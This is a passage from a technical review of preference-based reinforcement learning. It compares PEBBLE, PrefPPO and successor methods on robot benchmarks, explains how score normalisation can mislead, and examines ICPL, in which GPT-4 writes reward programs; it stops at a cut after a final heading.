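| Door unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Door open | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Door close | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Window close | 500 | 86% | 99% |

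RUNE did better on all six tasks, but some of the differences are due to a single run. On closing a door, PEBBLE's score was 80 per cent with a standard deviation of 40, which is what five runs give when four always succeed and one always fails. Liang and colleagues also tuned RUNE's exploration settings and reported the best results, while PEBBLE has no exploration bonus to tune. The consistency across tasks is better evidence than any single difference.

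Liang and colleagues also tested three other exploration bonuses: PEBBLE's own entropy reward used throughout training, a bonus for states that a network predicts badly, and a bonus for steps where several networks disagree about the next state. All three made PEBBLE learn faster on these tasks, though RUNE helped the most. A good part of the improvement may therefore come simply from continuing to explore.

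RUNE changes exploration, but it also improves reward learning. On a door-opening task, its reward models were closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's, as measured by EPIC, a method for comparing reward functions. This is to be expected if more varied behaviour leads to more useful queries. One therefore can't tell from the final success rate how much of the gain came from finding the door handle sooner and how much from a better reward model.

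### Planning with a learned model

*UBP2* explores more deliberately by learning to predict how the robot's state will change and using these predictions to try out movements before making them. An earlier paper, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, found that a learned model reduces the number of environment interactions needed. According to *UBP2*, that paper's method relied on human demonstrations and a model trained in advance, whereas UBP2 learns everything from scratch.

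UBP2 keeps ensembles of dynamics models, reward models and value networks. At every time step, it generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and looks for those with the highest score:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu_r + \lambda_r\sigma_r + \lambda_d\sigma_d\big) + \gamma^H\big(\mu_q + \lambda_q\sigma_q\big)$$

The $\mu$ terms are the predicted reward at each step and the predicted value of everything after step $H$. The $\sigma$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the value. The robot carries out only the first action and then plans again. The program adjusts the weights $\lambda$ automatically during training. Once the query budget runs out, the robot stops planning and follows an ordinary policy trained on the learned reward, because people no longer compare clips of uncertain behaviour.

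The researchers compared UBP2 with RUNE, Meta-Reward-Net and a version of their planner that lacks the new query rule and ignores uncertainty. They measured success throughout a million steps on ten Meta-world tasks, so a method scores higher if it succeeds early. UBP2 averaged 76.1 per cent, the plain planner 62.6, Meta-Reward-Net 61.6 and RUNE 60.8. Planning with a learned model therefore added at most two points by itself, and most of the improvement came from accounting for uncertainty and choosing queries with the new rule.

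The team then removed one part at a time, with five runs per version:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1% |
| Without reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| Without value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| Without dynamics uncertainty | 69.8% |
| Without the new query rule | 69.3% |

Reward uncertainty, the only kind that RUNE uses, made hardly any difference here. This suggests that seeking out unfamiliar behaviour matters more than which models measure the unfamiliarity. The finding doesn't contradict RUNE's results, since uncertainty about the dynamics may already send the robot to the same unfamiliar places. The results for single tasks are much less certain. On opening a door, for example, the version without reward uncertainty scored 84.5 per cent, compared with 70.7 per cent for the full method.

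UBP2 also had an advantage in tuning, because the team chose its planning horizon separately for each task. Planning 11 steps ahead worked better than planning seven on the three tasks they show, but took more computing. Their proof that the average shortfall per episode shrinks over time assumes a perfect planner and a type of statistical model that the program doesn't use.

### Which additions carry over to PrefPPO

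The original papers tested three of these additions with PrefPPO as well as PEBBLE.

| Addition | Main effect | Tested with PrefPPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Lets the policy reuse old data | Not needed, because PPO keeps no old rewards |
| Exploration before the first query | Exploration | Yes, with gains on Quadruped and Walker |
| SURF | Better reward learning | No |
| REED | Better reward learning | Yes, with the clearest gains on Quadruped |
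| Meta-Reward-Net | Better reward learning | No, and PPO has no $Q$ network to check |
| RUNE | Exploration | Yes, on pressing a button |
| UBP2 | Exploration and choice of queries, with old data reused to learn the dynamics | No, and planning would replace PPO while queries last |

RUNE was tested with PrefPPO on one task, where success rose from 46 to 64 per cent with 20,000 queries and from 35 to 51 per cent with 10,000. The first difference is about one and a half times its standard error and the second is less than one standard error, so five runs aren't enough to establish a gain. The random bonus in REC, which also grows with the spread of the reward models, gave similarly uncertain results on the drone.

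SURF looks like the most promising addition that nobody in these papers has tested with PrefPPO. Its cropping needs only clips the teacher has already compared, and its pseudo-labels need only unlabelled clips, which the program can keep for the reward model after PPO has finished with them. Until somebody tests SURF with PrefPPO, comparing SURF on PEBBLE with ordinary PrefPPO will overstate the benefit of off-policy learning, because only PEBBLE gets the better-trained reward model.

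## Comparing the methods on locomotion and manipulation tasks

Published comparisons of PEBBLE and PrefPPO seem to disagree. Lee and colleagues found PEBBLE ahead on most tasks in their B-Pref benchmark, but in the REED paper by Metcalf and colleagues, PrefPPO scores higher on Walker and Quadruped at every budget. Most of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams calculated their scores. The evidence for PEBBLE is strongest on robot-arm tasks, where it leads in both sets of results.

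### Scoring a training run

The basic score is the trained policy's average true return over several episodes, with the number of queries fixed before training. On the Meta-world arm tasks, the success rate replaces the return. Repeating the test with different numbers of queries shows how efficiently a method uses feedback.

Measuring sample efficiency requires a learning curve, which plots the score against simulation steps. The curve should include the steps spent exploring before the first query, as the curves in the PEBBLE paper do.

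The ranking of the methods can depend on when training stops. After 500,000 steps, SAC may have nearly finished learning while PPO has barely started. Comparing them at that point is useful if simulation is slow. If simulation is fast, it makes more sense to train both until their learning curves flatten. A paper can report both results, since the longer run includes the first 500,000 steps.

Scores also vary a lot between training runs of the same method. Suppose eight runs score 200, 700, 720, 740, 760, 780, 800 and 820. The one bad run pulls the mean down to 690. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest, which gives 750. Lee and colleagues use the IQM over ten runs as their main score in B-Pref.

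The IQM is steadier than the mean, but it can hide failures. If a second run had scored 200 instead of 700, the IQM would still be 750, even though a quarter of the runs had failed. That failure rate matters to someone who can train only one policy. B-Pref's appendix therefore also gives the mean, the median and the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score.

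Lee and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw ten runs at random, with replacement, from the original ten and calculate the IQM of the new set. They repeat this many times, and the middle 95 per cent of the resulting values is the confidence interval. The interval reflects random variation between runs but not the effect of the choice of tasks or settings.

### How normalising can reverse a ranking

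Lee and colleagues define normalised return as

$$\frac{\text{average return with learned rewards}}{\text{average return with the true reward}}$$

Normalised return divides a method's return by the return its learner gets with the true reward. This makes tasks with different reward scales easier to compare, but it can mislead when two methods use different learners. Suppose PrefPPO scores 540 points on a task where PPO scores 600 with the true reward, and PEBBLE scores 765 on the same task, where SAC scores 900. PrefPPO has the higher normalised return, 0.90 against 0.85, although PEBBLE's policy scores 225 points more.

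In this example, SAC scores 300 points more than PPO when both train on the true reward. Learning from comparisons instead lowers the score by 135 points for PEBBLE, which uses SAC, and by only 60 for PrefPPO, which uses PPO, so the gap narrows to 225. Normalised return measures these losses, which makes it a reasonable way to study reward learning, but a person choosing a method for a robot needs the actual returns, 765 for PEBBLE and 540 for PrefPPO.

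Papers differ in what they divide by and in when they measure it:

| Comparison | Denominator | Point of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | None | Whole learning curve, with the eventual levels of PPO and Preference PPO marked |
| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref locomotion | Reinforcement learning with the true reward, algorithm not named | After convergence |
| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref arm tasks | None (success rate) | After convergence |
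| Metcalf and colleagues, REED | SAC for the PEBBLE-based methods, not stated separately for PrefPPO | Average over the whole of training |
| Merk and colleagues, drone study | None | Best point during training |

B-Pref probably divides PEBBLE's return by SAC's return and PrefPPO's return by PPO's, because Lee and colleagues trained both SAC and PPO on the true reward and introduced the ratio to compare different algorithms. If so, B-Pref's locomotion scores can mislead in the same way as the invented example. The arm scores avoid this problem because they are success rates, and a rate of 60 per cent means the same for either learner.

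### PEBBLE against PrefPPO with error-free answers

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with the older Preference PPO on Cheetah-run, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk. They trained PEBBLE with 1,400, 700 or 400 queries, and Preference PPO with 2,100 or 1,400. An error-free simulated teacher answered the queries, and they ran every version ten times. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward, while Preference PPO didn't match PPO trained on the true reward.

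The result was similar on six Meta-world tasks. PEBBLE matched SAC's success rate and beat Preference PPO on every task, although Preference PPO received at least as many answers.

PEBBLE as a whole worked better, but these results don't show why, because the two methods differed in learner, exploration and choice of pairs. The paper's other experiments help separate these differences. Exploration also helped Preference PPO on Walker and Quadruped, so it accounts for some of PEBBLE's lead on those tasks. Choosing pairs by entropy made no difference to PEBBLE on Walker and Cheetah, so it is unlikely to explain the lead there. On Cheetah, Lee and colleagues mention no gain from either exploration or choosing pairs by entropy, so the lead most likely came from SAC and its reuse of old experience.

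B-Pref makes a cleaner comparison of PEBBLE and PrefPPO. Lee and colleagues gave both methods exploration and disagreement sampling, tuned each one separately for every task, and tested them on Walker, Quadruped, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. Each budget requires 480 training runs, because the two methods are tested on four tasks with six simulated teachers and ten runs per setting. PEBBLE did better on most of the tasks, by especially large margins on the two arm tasks. The paper reports these scores only in plots.

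The two methods were still not treated identically. PrefPPO had the longer exploration phase, but on Walker it divided its 32,000 steps among 32 copies of the robot, so each copy completed only about 1,000. That gave PPO just two batches to learn from, so the extra steps didn't necessarily improve exploration.

The large gap that B-Pref reports on the arm tasks may also come partly from PPO itself. If PPO learns these tasks poorly even with the true reward, PrefPPO will too, however good its reward model is. The success rates are still the right basis for choosing between the complete methods, but they can't show which one learned the better reward.

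Training new SAC policies from scratch on frozen reward models from both PEBBLE and PrefPPO would compare the rewards without the difference between PPO and SAC. Metcalf and colleagues did this for PEBBLE. On Walker, the new policies usually did slightly worse than those trained alongside the reward model, which suggests that the reward model had overfitted to the experience it was trained on. On Quadruped, the result depended on the number of answers. None of these papers reports the same experiment for PrefPPO.

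### Why PrefPPO leads in the REED tables

Metcalf and colleagues worked at Apple, independently of the Berkeley team behind PEBBLE and B-Pref, although they used the B-Pref code. Their 2022 workshop paper, Metcalf and colleagues, printed scores for PEBBLE and PrefPPO side by side, and the appendix of the later conference paper extends the comparison to more budgets. These are the locomotion scores without REED, averaged over ten runs with an error-free teacher:

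| Task | Method | 50 answers | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | PEBBLE | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| | PrefPPO | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Quadruped-walk | PEBBLE | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| | PrefPPO | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah-run | PEBBLE | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | PrefPPO | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

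On the arm tasks, the order is reversed at every budget:

| Task | Method | 2,500 answers | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | PEBBLE | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| | PrefPPO | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Sweep into | PEBBLE | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| | PrefPPO | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Chance can't explain all of PrefPPO's leads. With 500 answers on Walker, the lead of 0.21 is about three and a half times its standard error. On Quadruped, the runs varied more, and PrefPPO's drop from 0.68 with 50 answers to 0.56 with 100 could be due to chance.

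The better explanation is the formula. Metcalf and colleagues compare the two policies at every point in training and average the ratios:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{R_t}{R^*_t}$$

Here $R_t$ is the true reward earned at point $t$ by the policy trained on learned rewards, and $R^*_t$ is the same for the policy trained on the true reward. A slow learner has an advantage under this formula, because two policies that have hardly learned anything earn about the same. These invented returns show the effect:

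| Point in training | SAC | PEBBLE | PPO | PrefPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second quarter | 800 | 300 | 150 | 140 |
| Third quarter | 900 | 700 | 300 | 270 |
| Last quarter | 900 | 850 | 450 | 380 |

PEBBLE has a lower average ratio than PrefPPO (0.65 compared with 0.92), but its final policy earns more points (850 compared with 380). PEBBLE's ratio is low mainly because SAC learned the task while PEBBLE was still collecting answers.

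The settings in the REED paper make this effect likely. Training on Walker lasted only 500,000 steps, and PPO collected 16,000 steps for each batch, so the policy learned from about 31 batches. Merk and colleagues trained PPO on the same task for four million steps. PPO had probably not learned to walk well by the end of the REED runs, even with the true reward.

On Walker, the teacher answered ten batches of questions 20,000 steps apart, finishing after roughly 200,000 steps, or 40 per cent of training. If PEBBLE's ratio to SAC averaged 0.35 during that time and 0.95 afterwards, its overall score would be 0.71. The reported score of 0.74 with 500 answers could therefore come from a policy that ended up nearly as good as SAC's.

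This explanation assumes that Metcalf and colleagues divided PrefPPO's reward by PPO's. In the published version, the caption of the main results table gives SAC as the denominator, but that table contains only PEBBLE-based methods. Elsewhere they define the denominator as a policy trained on the true reward, without naming an algorithm. If it were SAC for PrefPPO as well, PrefPPO with 1,000 answers would have learned Walker about as fast as SAC did with the true reward. That doesn't fit the rest of the paper, where they describe PrefPPO as learning slowly and exclude it from their image experiments because it performed poorly.

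The denominator matters less on the arm tasks. PEBBLE scores higher there, so its raw performance must also be better as long as SAC does at least as well as PPO with the true reward. The formula may also help a slow learner less on these tasks, because an untrained Walker already collects some reward for its posture, while an untrained arm almost never sweeps an object into a hole. If the scores compare success rates, as the learning curves do, PrefPPO would have almost no early successes to raise its average.

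PrefPPO may still have a real advantage at small budgets. A reward model trained on 50 answers makes many mistakes, and SAC may exploit them faster than PPO does. Nobody has published the average final return of both methods at these budgets, or the returns of SAC and PPO trained on the true reward. Without those numbers, the tables are weak evidence that PrefPPO produces the better walking robot.

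The team's settings for the two methods also differed from B-Pref's. PPO's clip range was 0.2, as in the PEBBLE paper, instead of B-Pref's 0.4. Metcalf and colleagues describe exploration before the first query only for the PEBBLE-based methods. If PrefPPO had none, it probably did worse than it could have.

### What the tables show about REED

REED, which trains part of the reward model to predict the robot's next state, helped PEBBLE much more consistently than PrefPPO. With PrefPPO, the contrastive version of REED raised the score on Quadruped from 0.68 to 1.2 with 50 answers and from 0.80 to 1.1 with 500. On Walker with 500 answers, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.93. The team attributes the smaller gains with PrefPPO to a lack of varied experience, since a robot that learns slowly keeps producing the same movements.

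A normalised return above 1 means that the policy earned more over the course of training than one trained on the true reward. This can happen because a learned reward can be easier to learn from. Metcalf and colleagues found that, with more than 200 answers on Quadruped, SAC learned faster from a frozen REED reward than from the true one.

On the arm tasks, it is doubtful that predicting the next state caused REED's gains. REED also changes the structure of PEBBLE's reward network. Metcalf and colleagues tested the new network in PEBBLE without the prediction task and concluded that it made no meaningful difference. That holds on Walker, but their own table gives a different picture for the arms:

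| Task and answers | PEBBLE | With the new network only | With contrastive REED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Button press, 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Button press, 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Sweep into, 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Sweep into, 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

With 2,500 answers, the new network alone did better than full REED on both arm tasks. The runs varied widely, so it's uncertain which version is better, but the network seems to account for much of REED's improvement over PEBBLE on these tasks. The network doesn't depend on SAC, so PrefPPO could use it too.

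Some cells in the tables are probably misprints. In the main table of the conference paper, contrastive REED scores 0.31 on Quadruped with 50 answers and Meta-Reward-Net (MRN) scores 0.83. The appendix and the workshop paper both give 0.83 for contrastive REED, with the same standard deviation that the main table gives for MRN, so the two entries were most likely swapped. Swapping them back would raise REED's average over the table from 0.64 to 0.69 and lower MRN's from 0.57 to 0.52. The appendix also gives the two versions of REED identical scores and standard deviations on Walker with 1,000 answers for all six teachers, which looks like a copying error.

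All the scores so far come from exact readings of the robot's joints and speeds. When PEBBLE learned from 50-by-50-pixel images instead, its score with 1,000 answers fell from 0.85 to 0.11 on Walker, from 0.86 to 0.47 on Quadruped and from 0.87 to 0.03 on Cheetah. Contrastive REED reached 0.61, 0.71 and 0.16 from images on the same three tasks. The image tests would be closer to the conditions of a real robot with only a camera, but there are no PrefPPO scores for them.

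### Results with faulty teachers

B-Pref also tested the methods with imperfect teachers. Lee and colleagues report that PEBBLE and PrefPPO both did fairly well when the labels were correct, including with the teacher that declares ties (Equal) and the one that discards poor pairs (Skip), but often did badly with the two that give wrong answers (Mistake and Stoc). A number of comparisons that is large enough in an error-free test may therefore be too small when people give the labels.

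The REED tables suggest that wrong answers hurt PEBBLE more. Metcalf and colleagues call the Stoc teacher "noisy". The table shows scores with 1,000 answers for the walking tasks and 20,000 for the arm tasks:

| Task | Method | Error-free | Mistake | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | PEBBLE | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| | PrefPPO | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Quadruped-walk | PEBBLE | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
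| | PrefPPO | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Button press | PEBBLE | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| | PrefPPO | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Sweep into | PEBBLE | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | PrefPPO | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

On Quadruped, making one in ten answers wrong lowered PEBBLE's score by 38 per cent and PrefPPO's by 2 per cent. PPO may be more robust because its clipped updates respond more slowly to a bad reward. Or PrefPPO may have learned so little that wrong answers could not lower its score much. B-Pref measured both methods after convergence and found poor results for both, which makes the second explanation more likely. On the arm tasks, PEBBLE with some wrong answers still scored higher than PrefPPO with none.

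Lee and colleagues also found that the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the error-free one on Quadruped. The REED tables support this for the Equal teacher. Over six budgets from 50 to 2,000 answers, PEBBLE averaged 0.61 with the error-free teacher and 0.74 with the Equal teacher, and it scored higher with the Equal teacher at every budget.

The Skip teachers are harder to compare because they work differently despite sharing a name. In the REED experiments, the Skip teacher discards a random tenth of all pairs instead of the poor ones. PEBBLE averaged 0.64 with this teacher and beat its own results with the error-free teacher at five of the six budgets. Discarding random pairs shouldn't help, so differences of a few hundredths in these tables are probably noise, even with ten runs.

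### Other reruns and recent PrefPPO scores

Metcalf and colleagues also reran three of PEBBLE's successors with their published settings. Over five tasks with two answer budgets each, PEBBLE and RUNE both averaged 0.46, SURF 0.55 and MRN 0.57 (or 0.52 if the entries were swapped). On Quadruped with 500 answers, RUNE scored 1.10 and PEBBLE 0.56. But RUNE did worse than PEBBLE on Cheetah with 500 answers (0.61 against 0.86) and on pressing a button with 10,000 answers (0.45 against 0.66).

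RUNE had beaten PEBBLE on all six arm tasks in its original paper, so its advantage seems to depend on the task or on tuning. The rerun is a useful check but not a neutral one, because Metcalf and colleagues tuned REED for each task and left the competing methods at settings that other teams had chosen for other experiments.

PEBBLE's score also varies between teams. On Quadruped with 1,000 answers, its final return was 53 per cent of SAC's in Hu and colleagues' experiments, while its score in the REED tables is 0.86, a ratio averaged over training. The averaging could explain much of the difference, because SAC takes a long time to learn Quadruped and the early ratios can be high. Results also varied widely between Hu and colleagues' runs.

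Recent PrefPPO scores on the standard tasks are scarce because newer papers mostly compare their methods with PEBBLE. *PB²* and *UBP2*, for instance, mainly use PEBBLE or its successors for comparison. The drone study by Merk and colleagues is the exception. On Walker with 1,000 simulated answers, their Preference PPO earned 0.77 times the return of PPO with the hand-written reward, compared with 1.0 in the REED tables.

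This difference fits the explanation based on slow learning. Merk and colleagues trained for eight times as many steps, which gave PPO time to use the true reward and pull ahead of PrefPPO. They also reported the best return during training, which would normally make a method look better than an average over the whole run, so the choice of score alone does not easily explain PrefPPO's lower ratio in the longer runs. But there were only three runs per version, and the two teams used different settings.

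PrefPPO's arm scores also depend on how they are measured. In the RUNE experiments, PrefPPO pressed the button in 46 per cent of attempts at the end of training with 20,000 answers, but its score in the REED tables is 0.18. PrefPPO is weak on this task, but the REED score may understate its final policy because it is averaged over training, including the long period before the arm first succeeds.

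### A checklist for a PrefPPO baseline

A team that wants to compare a new method with PrefPPO can avoid most of these problems:

1. **Name the version.** Give the clip range, batch size, learning rate, exploration steps and source of the code. The 2017 method, Preference PPO and B-Pref's PrefPPO are different enough to produce different scores.
2. **Match the answers.** Use the same teacher, clip length and number of usable labels for both methods. Describe the teacher's rules as well, because two papers can use the name "Skip" for different teachers.
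3. **Give both methods exploration and the same rule for choosing pairs.** Count the exploration steps in the learning curves, and check that PPO gets enough batches from them to change its policy. A run with random pairs shows whether disagreement sampling is holding PrefPPO back.
4. **Tune both methods with the same effort.** Try the same number of settings for each, and report how many training runs the search took. Schedule PPO's queries by policy updates, since an interval that suits SAC may cover only one or two PPO batches.
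5. **Train PPO for long enough.** Continue until PPO with the true reward stops improving, and report the scores at a shorter step count as well if simulation is expensive.
6. **Publish the raw numbers.** Report the final true return or success rate for the new method, PrefPPO, PPO and SAC. Readers can then calculate any ratio themselves.
7. **Run each version at least ten times.** Give the interquartile mean with a confidence interval, and say how many runs failed.
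8. **Add shared improvements to both sides.** A new reward network or SURF's cropping can work with PPO too.
9. **Test the frozen rewards.** Train the same algorithm from scratch on the final reward model from each method. If the policies perform equally well, the original gap came from policy training and not from a better reward.

The sixth item takes no extra work, because the experimenter already needs these returns to calculate the normalised scores. The fifth takes the most compute for PPO, but may finish in minutes on a fast simulator.

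## PrefPPO as a baseline for rewards written by language models

A language model can write a reward function as a short program and revise it based on people's choices between videos. In *ICPL*, first released in 2024, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) call this in-context preference learning and report that it needs at least 30 times fewer queries than PrefPPO and other methods that fit a neural reward model. ICPL's advantage over PrefPPO is large and probably real, but most of it comes from what the language model already knows about the tasks.

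### Six programs, five rounds

"In-context" means that the language model's weights never change, so it can learn about the person's preferences only from the text in its prompt. Each round has four steps:

1. **Write.** GPT-4 reads a short task description and the code that defines the robot's states and actions, then writes six reward programs. It replaces any that don't run.
2. **Train.** PPO trains one policy on each program.
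3. **Choose.** A person watches a video of each finished policy and picks the best and the worst.
4. **Revise.** The prompt now includes the best and worst programs, a record of how each term in their rewards changed during training, and a description of how the best programs changed from round to round. GPT-4 writes six new programs, with instructions to build on the best one and to rescale, rewrite or drop terms that training couldn't improve.

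After five rounds, the person compares the five winners and picks one.

In one experiment, the task was to make a humanoid run as fast as possible. The best program in the first round gave half its weight to speed and split the rest between staying near a target speed and avoiding large motor commands. GPT-4 raised the weight on speed to 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.8. In the fifth round, it added a reward for staying upright. The best policy's score rose from 5.8 to 8.2.

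To compare ICPL with PrefPPO, Yu and colleagues convert the person's choices into pairwise queries. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so a round costs nine. Five rounds cost 45, and choosing among the five winners adds four. For $K$ programs and $N$ rounds,

$$Q = N\big[(K-1)+(K-2)\big] + (N-1) = (K-1)\times 2N - 1$$

With $K=6$ and $N=5$, this gives $5 \times 10 - 1 = 49$ comparisons. This slightly overstates how many comparisons ICPL needs, because seven are enough to find both the best and the worst of six.

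### PrefPPO on IsaacGym

Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF on nine IsaacGym tasks. They gave the three baselines 49, 150, 1,500 or 15,000 queries and used IsaacGym's default settings for PPO and SAC. PrefPPO kept its exploration phase and disagreement sampling.

Yu and colleagues' main change to PrefPPO was to have the teacher compare complete trajectories of different lengths instead of short segments. They did this because IsaacGym episodes can end early, for instance when a robot falls, and they wanted to leave the tasks as they were. They also tried padding short trajectories with zeros and cutting segments from the result, but this didn't work, perhaps because most segments contain only padding if a robot falls after, say, 100 of 1,000 steps.

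Comparing complete trajectories of different lengths can determine the constant added to every step's reward, which equal-length clips can't. But complete trajectories make it harder to work out which steps the teacher liked, because one label may cover 1,000 steps instead of the 50 in a segment. Christiano and colleagues had found that the reward model learned less per frame from longer clips, and that loss matters more with only 49 labels.

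Long trajectories may also weaken disagreement sampling. If a reward model favours one of two 500-step trajectories by an average of 0.05 points per step, the total lead is 25 points, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives that trajectory a probability near 1 of being preferred. If all three reward models are this confident, every pair that splits them has almost the same disagreement score, so the score can't be used to pick out the most informative of these pairs. Yu and colleagues report no run with random pairs, so the effect of disagreement sampling on their PrefPPO scores is unknown.

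PEBBLE used the same exploration phase. The team kept SURF's pseudo-labels but removed its cropping, because they thought changing a trajectory's length might change how good it looked. Cropping had helped SURF on Walker in its original experiments, so this version may be weaker.

### Scores on the nine tasks

The tasks are scored differently. In Cartpole and BallBalance, the score is how long the robot keeps a pole or ball in place. In Quadcopter it is the distance from a target, and in ANYmal it is the error in following speed commands, both with a minus sign, so a perfect score is zero. In Ant and Humanoid it is forward progress. In FrankaCabinet it is the share of robot arms that open a cabinet, and in the two hand tasks it is the number of times in a row the hand turns an object to a target orientation.

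| Task | PrefPPO, 49 queries | PrefPPO, 150 | PrefPPO, 1,500 | PrefPPO, 15,000 | Best of PEBBLE and SURF at any budget | ICPL, 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 |
| BallBalance | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 |
| Quadcopter | −1.07 | −0.96 | −0.49 | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.02 |
| ANYmal | −1.86 | −1.82 | −1.42 | −1.36 | −0.73 | −0.01 |
| Ant | 0.74 | 0.17 | 4.46 | 4.63 | 9.36 | 12.04 |
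| Humanoid | 0.46 | 0.61 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 6.16 | 9.23 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.325 | 0.040 | 0.861 | 1.000 |
| ShadowHand | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 13.23 |
| AllegroHand | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 25.03 |

ICPL leads on all seven of the harder tasks. On the two easy ones, GPT-4's first programs worked, so Yu and colleagues count only the five comparisons needed to pick one. PrefPPO failed with five queries but reached the same score with 49, so on these two tasks it needs at most ten times as many comparisons as ICPL.

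The thirtyfold figure presumably comes from dividing 1,500 by 49. By the same reasoning, the reduction in queries on the harder tasks could be more than 300-fold, since 15,000 queries weren't enough for the baselines either. But a ratio of query counts makes sense only if the baseline would eventually catch up with more queries, and extra queries mostly stopped helping PrefPPO. Ten times as many answers raised its Ant score by 4 per cent and left Humanoid unchanged. On FrankaCabinet, its score fell from 0.325 to 0.040.

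PrefPPO was held back by something other than a shortage of answers. The default PPO settings were tuned for these tasks, so the learned reward is the most likely problem, perhaps because of the complete trajectories. Running PPO on the benchmark's own reward would help to test this, but the results tables include no such run.

### Where the lead comes from

The most informative control is a version of ICPL called OpenLoop. GPT-4 writes 30 reward programs without any feedback, PPO trains a policy on each, and the best policy's score is used. OpenLoop scored 9.35 on Ant, 8.31 on Humanoid, 9.48 on ShadowHand and 23.88 on AllegroHand. It beat PrefPPO on all seven harder tasks at every query budget. OpenLoop closes 71 to 100 per cent of the gap between PrefPPO with 49 queries and ICPL, depending on the task.

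GPT-4's advantage over PrefPPO comes mostly from the information it starts with. It gets a task description stating that the ant should run forward and code showing which variable holds the speed, while PrefPPO has to infer both from comparisons. Yu and colleagues never showed GPT-4 the benchmark's reward functions, but its training data may have included the public code for these tasks. They argue that OpenLoop's lower scores are evidence against memorisation. However, those scores are close enough to ICPL's that partial memorisation remains possible.

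ICPL also has the advantage of more computing. One ICPL experiment trains 30 policies, while a PrefPPO run trains one. On Humanoid, ICPL took 16.4 hours, while PrefPPO took 1.9 hours with 49 queries and 2.2 hours with 1,500. In the time ICPL took, an experimenter could run PrefPPO seven or eight times and ask a person to choose the best result. Yu and colleagues point out that PEBBLE with 1,500 queries took 16.6 hours, about as long as ICPL. PEBBLE scored only 4.1, so computing time can't explain ICPL's lead over it.

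Training policies to completion also makes each of ICPL's queries more useful. PrefPPO uses some of its queries on clips of a robot that can barely move, whereas every ICPL video shows the outcome of a particular reward program. Six programs also tend to produce six different behaviours, which a person can tell apart more easily than two clips of the same policy. However, these benefits require additional simulation.

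The scoring also favours ICPL. Each method's score is the best of five experiments, measured at the best point in training, which means the best of five policies for PrefPPO but the best of 150 for ICPL. Choosing among the 30 policies within one ICPL experiment is fair, because the 49 queries account for that choice, but taking the best of the five experiments overstates the result, because someone who runs ICPL once can expect only an average one.

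Even so, the published standard deviations show that this can't account for ICPL's lead over PrefPPO. The average of five numbers is never more than two standard deviations below the highest. ICPL's best score on Ant is 12.04 with a standard deviation of 1.69, so its average is at least 8.66, well above PrefPPO's best of 4.63. The same calculation puts ICPL's average above PrefPPO's best score on all seven harder tasks. Against PEBBLE and SURF, it is inconclusive on Ant and FrankaCabinet. In the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* version of the paper, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the main scores deliberately reflect the strongest candidate and report that ICPL's average across rounds also beats the baselines.

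The baselines' simulated teacher compared totals of the dense reward, which scores every step and includes helpful extra terms, while ICPL's used the sparse reward, which measures only the task itself. Yu and colleagues intended this to favour the baselines, and on some tasks it did. On Quadcopter, PrefPPO scored −1.32 with 15,000 sparse labels and −0.25 with dense ones. On Humanoid, however, its best score was higher with sparse labels (2.48) than with dense ones (1.33), perhaps because the dense reward's extra terms led the policy away from behaviour that scores well on the sparse measure used for evaluation. PrefPPO scored far below ICPL with either kind of label.

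The comparison therefore suggests that when a goal is easy to describe in words and simulation takes little compute, asking a language model for several reward programs and choosing among the results works much better than this version of PrefPPO. It does not show that GPT-4 learns more from each answer than a neural reward model does. Testing that would require giving PrefPPO the same starting knowledge, for example by having it learn a correction to GPT-4's first program.

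*Residual Reward Models* describes a related experiment with PEBBLE that shows such a head start can mislead. A language model wrote a reward for a walking task, and the researchers froze it without revision. The reward included the right quantities (forward speed, uprightness and torso height), but it penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, neither of which the task treats as a mistake. It also rewarded the robot for not walking. The learned correction had to cancel part of this reward before it could help. ICPL has a better chance of catching such errors because someone sees the resulting behaviour before the next revision.

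### What the person's choices add

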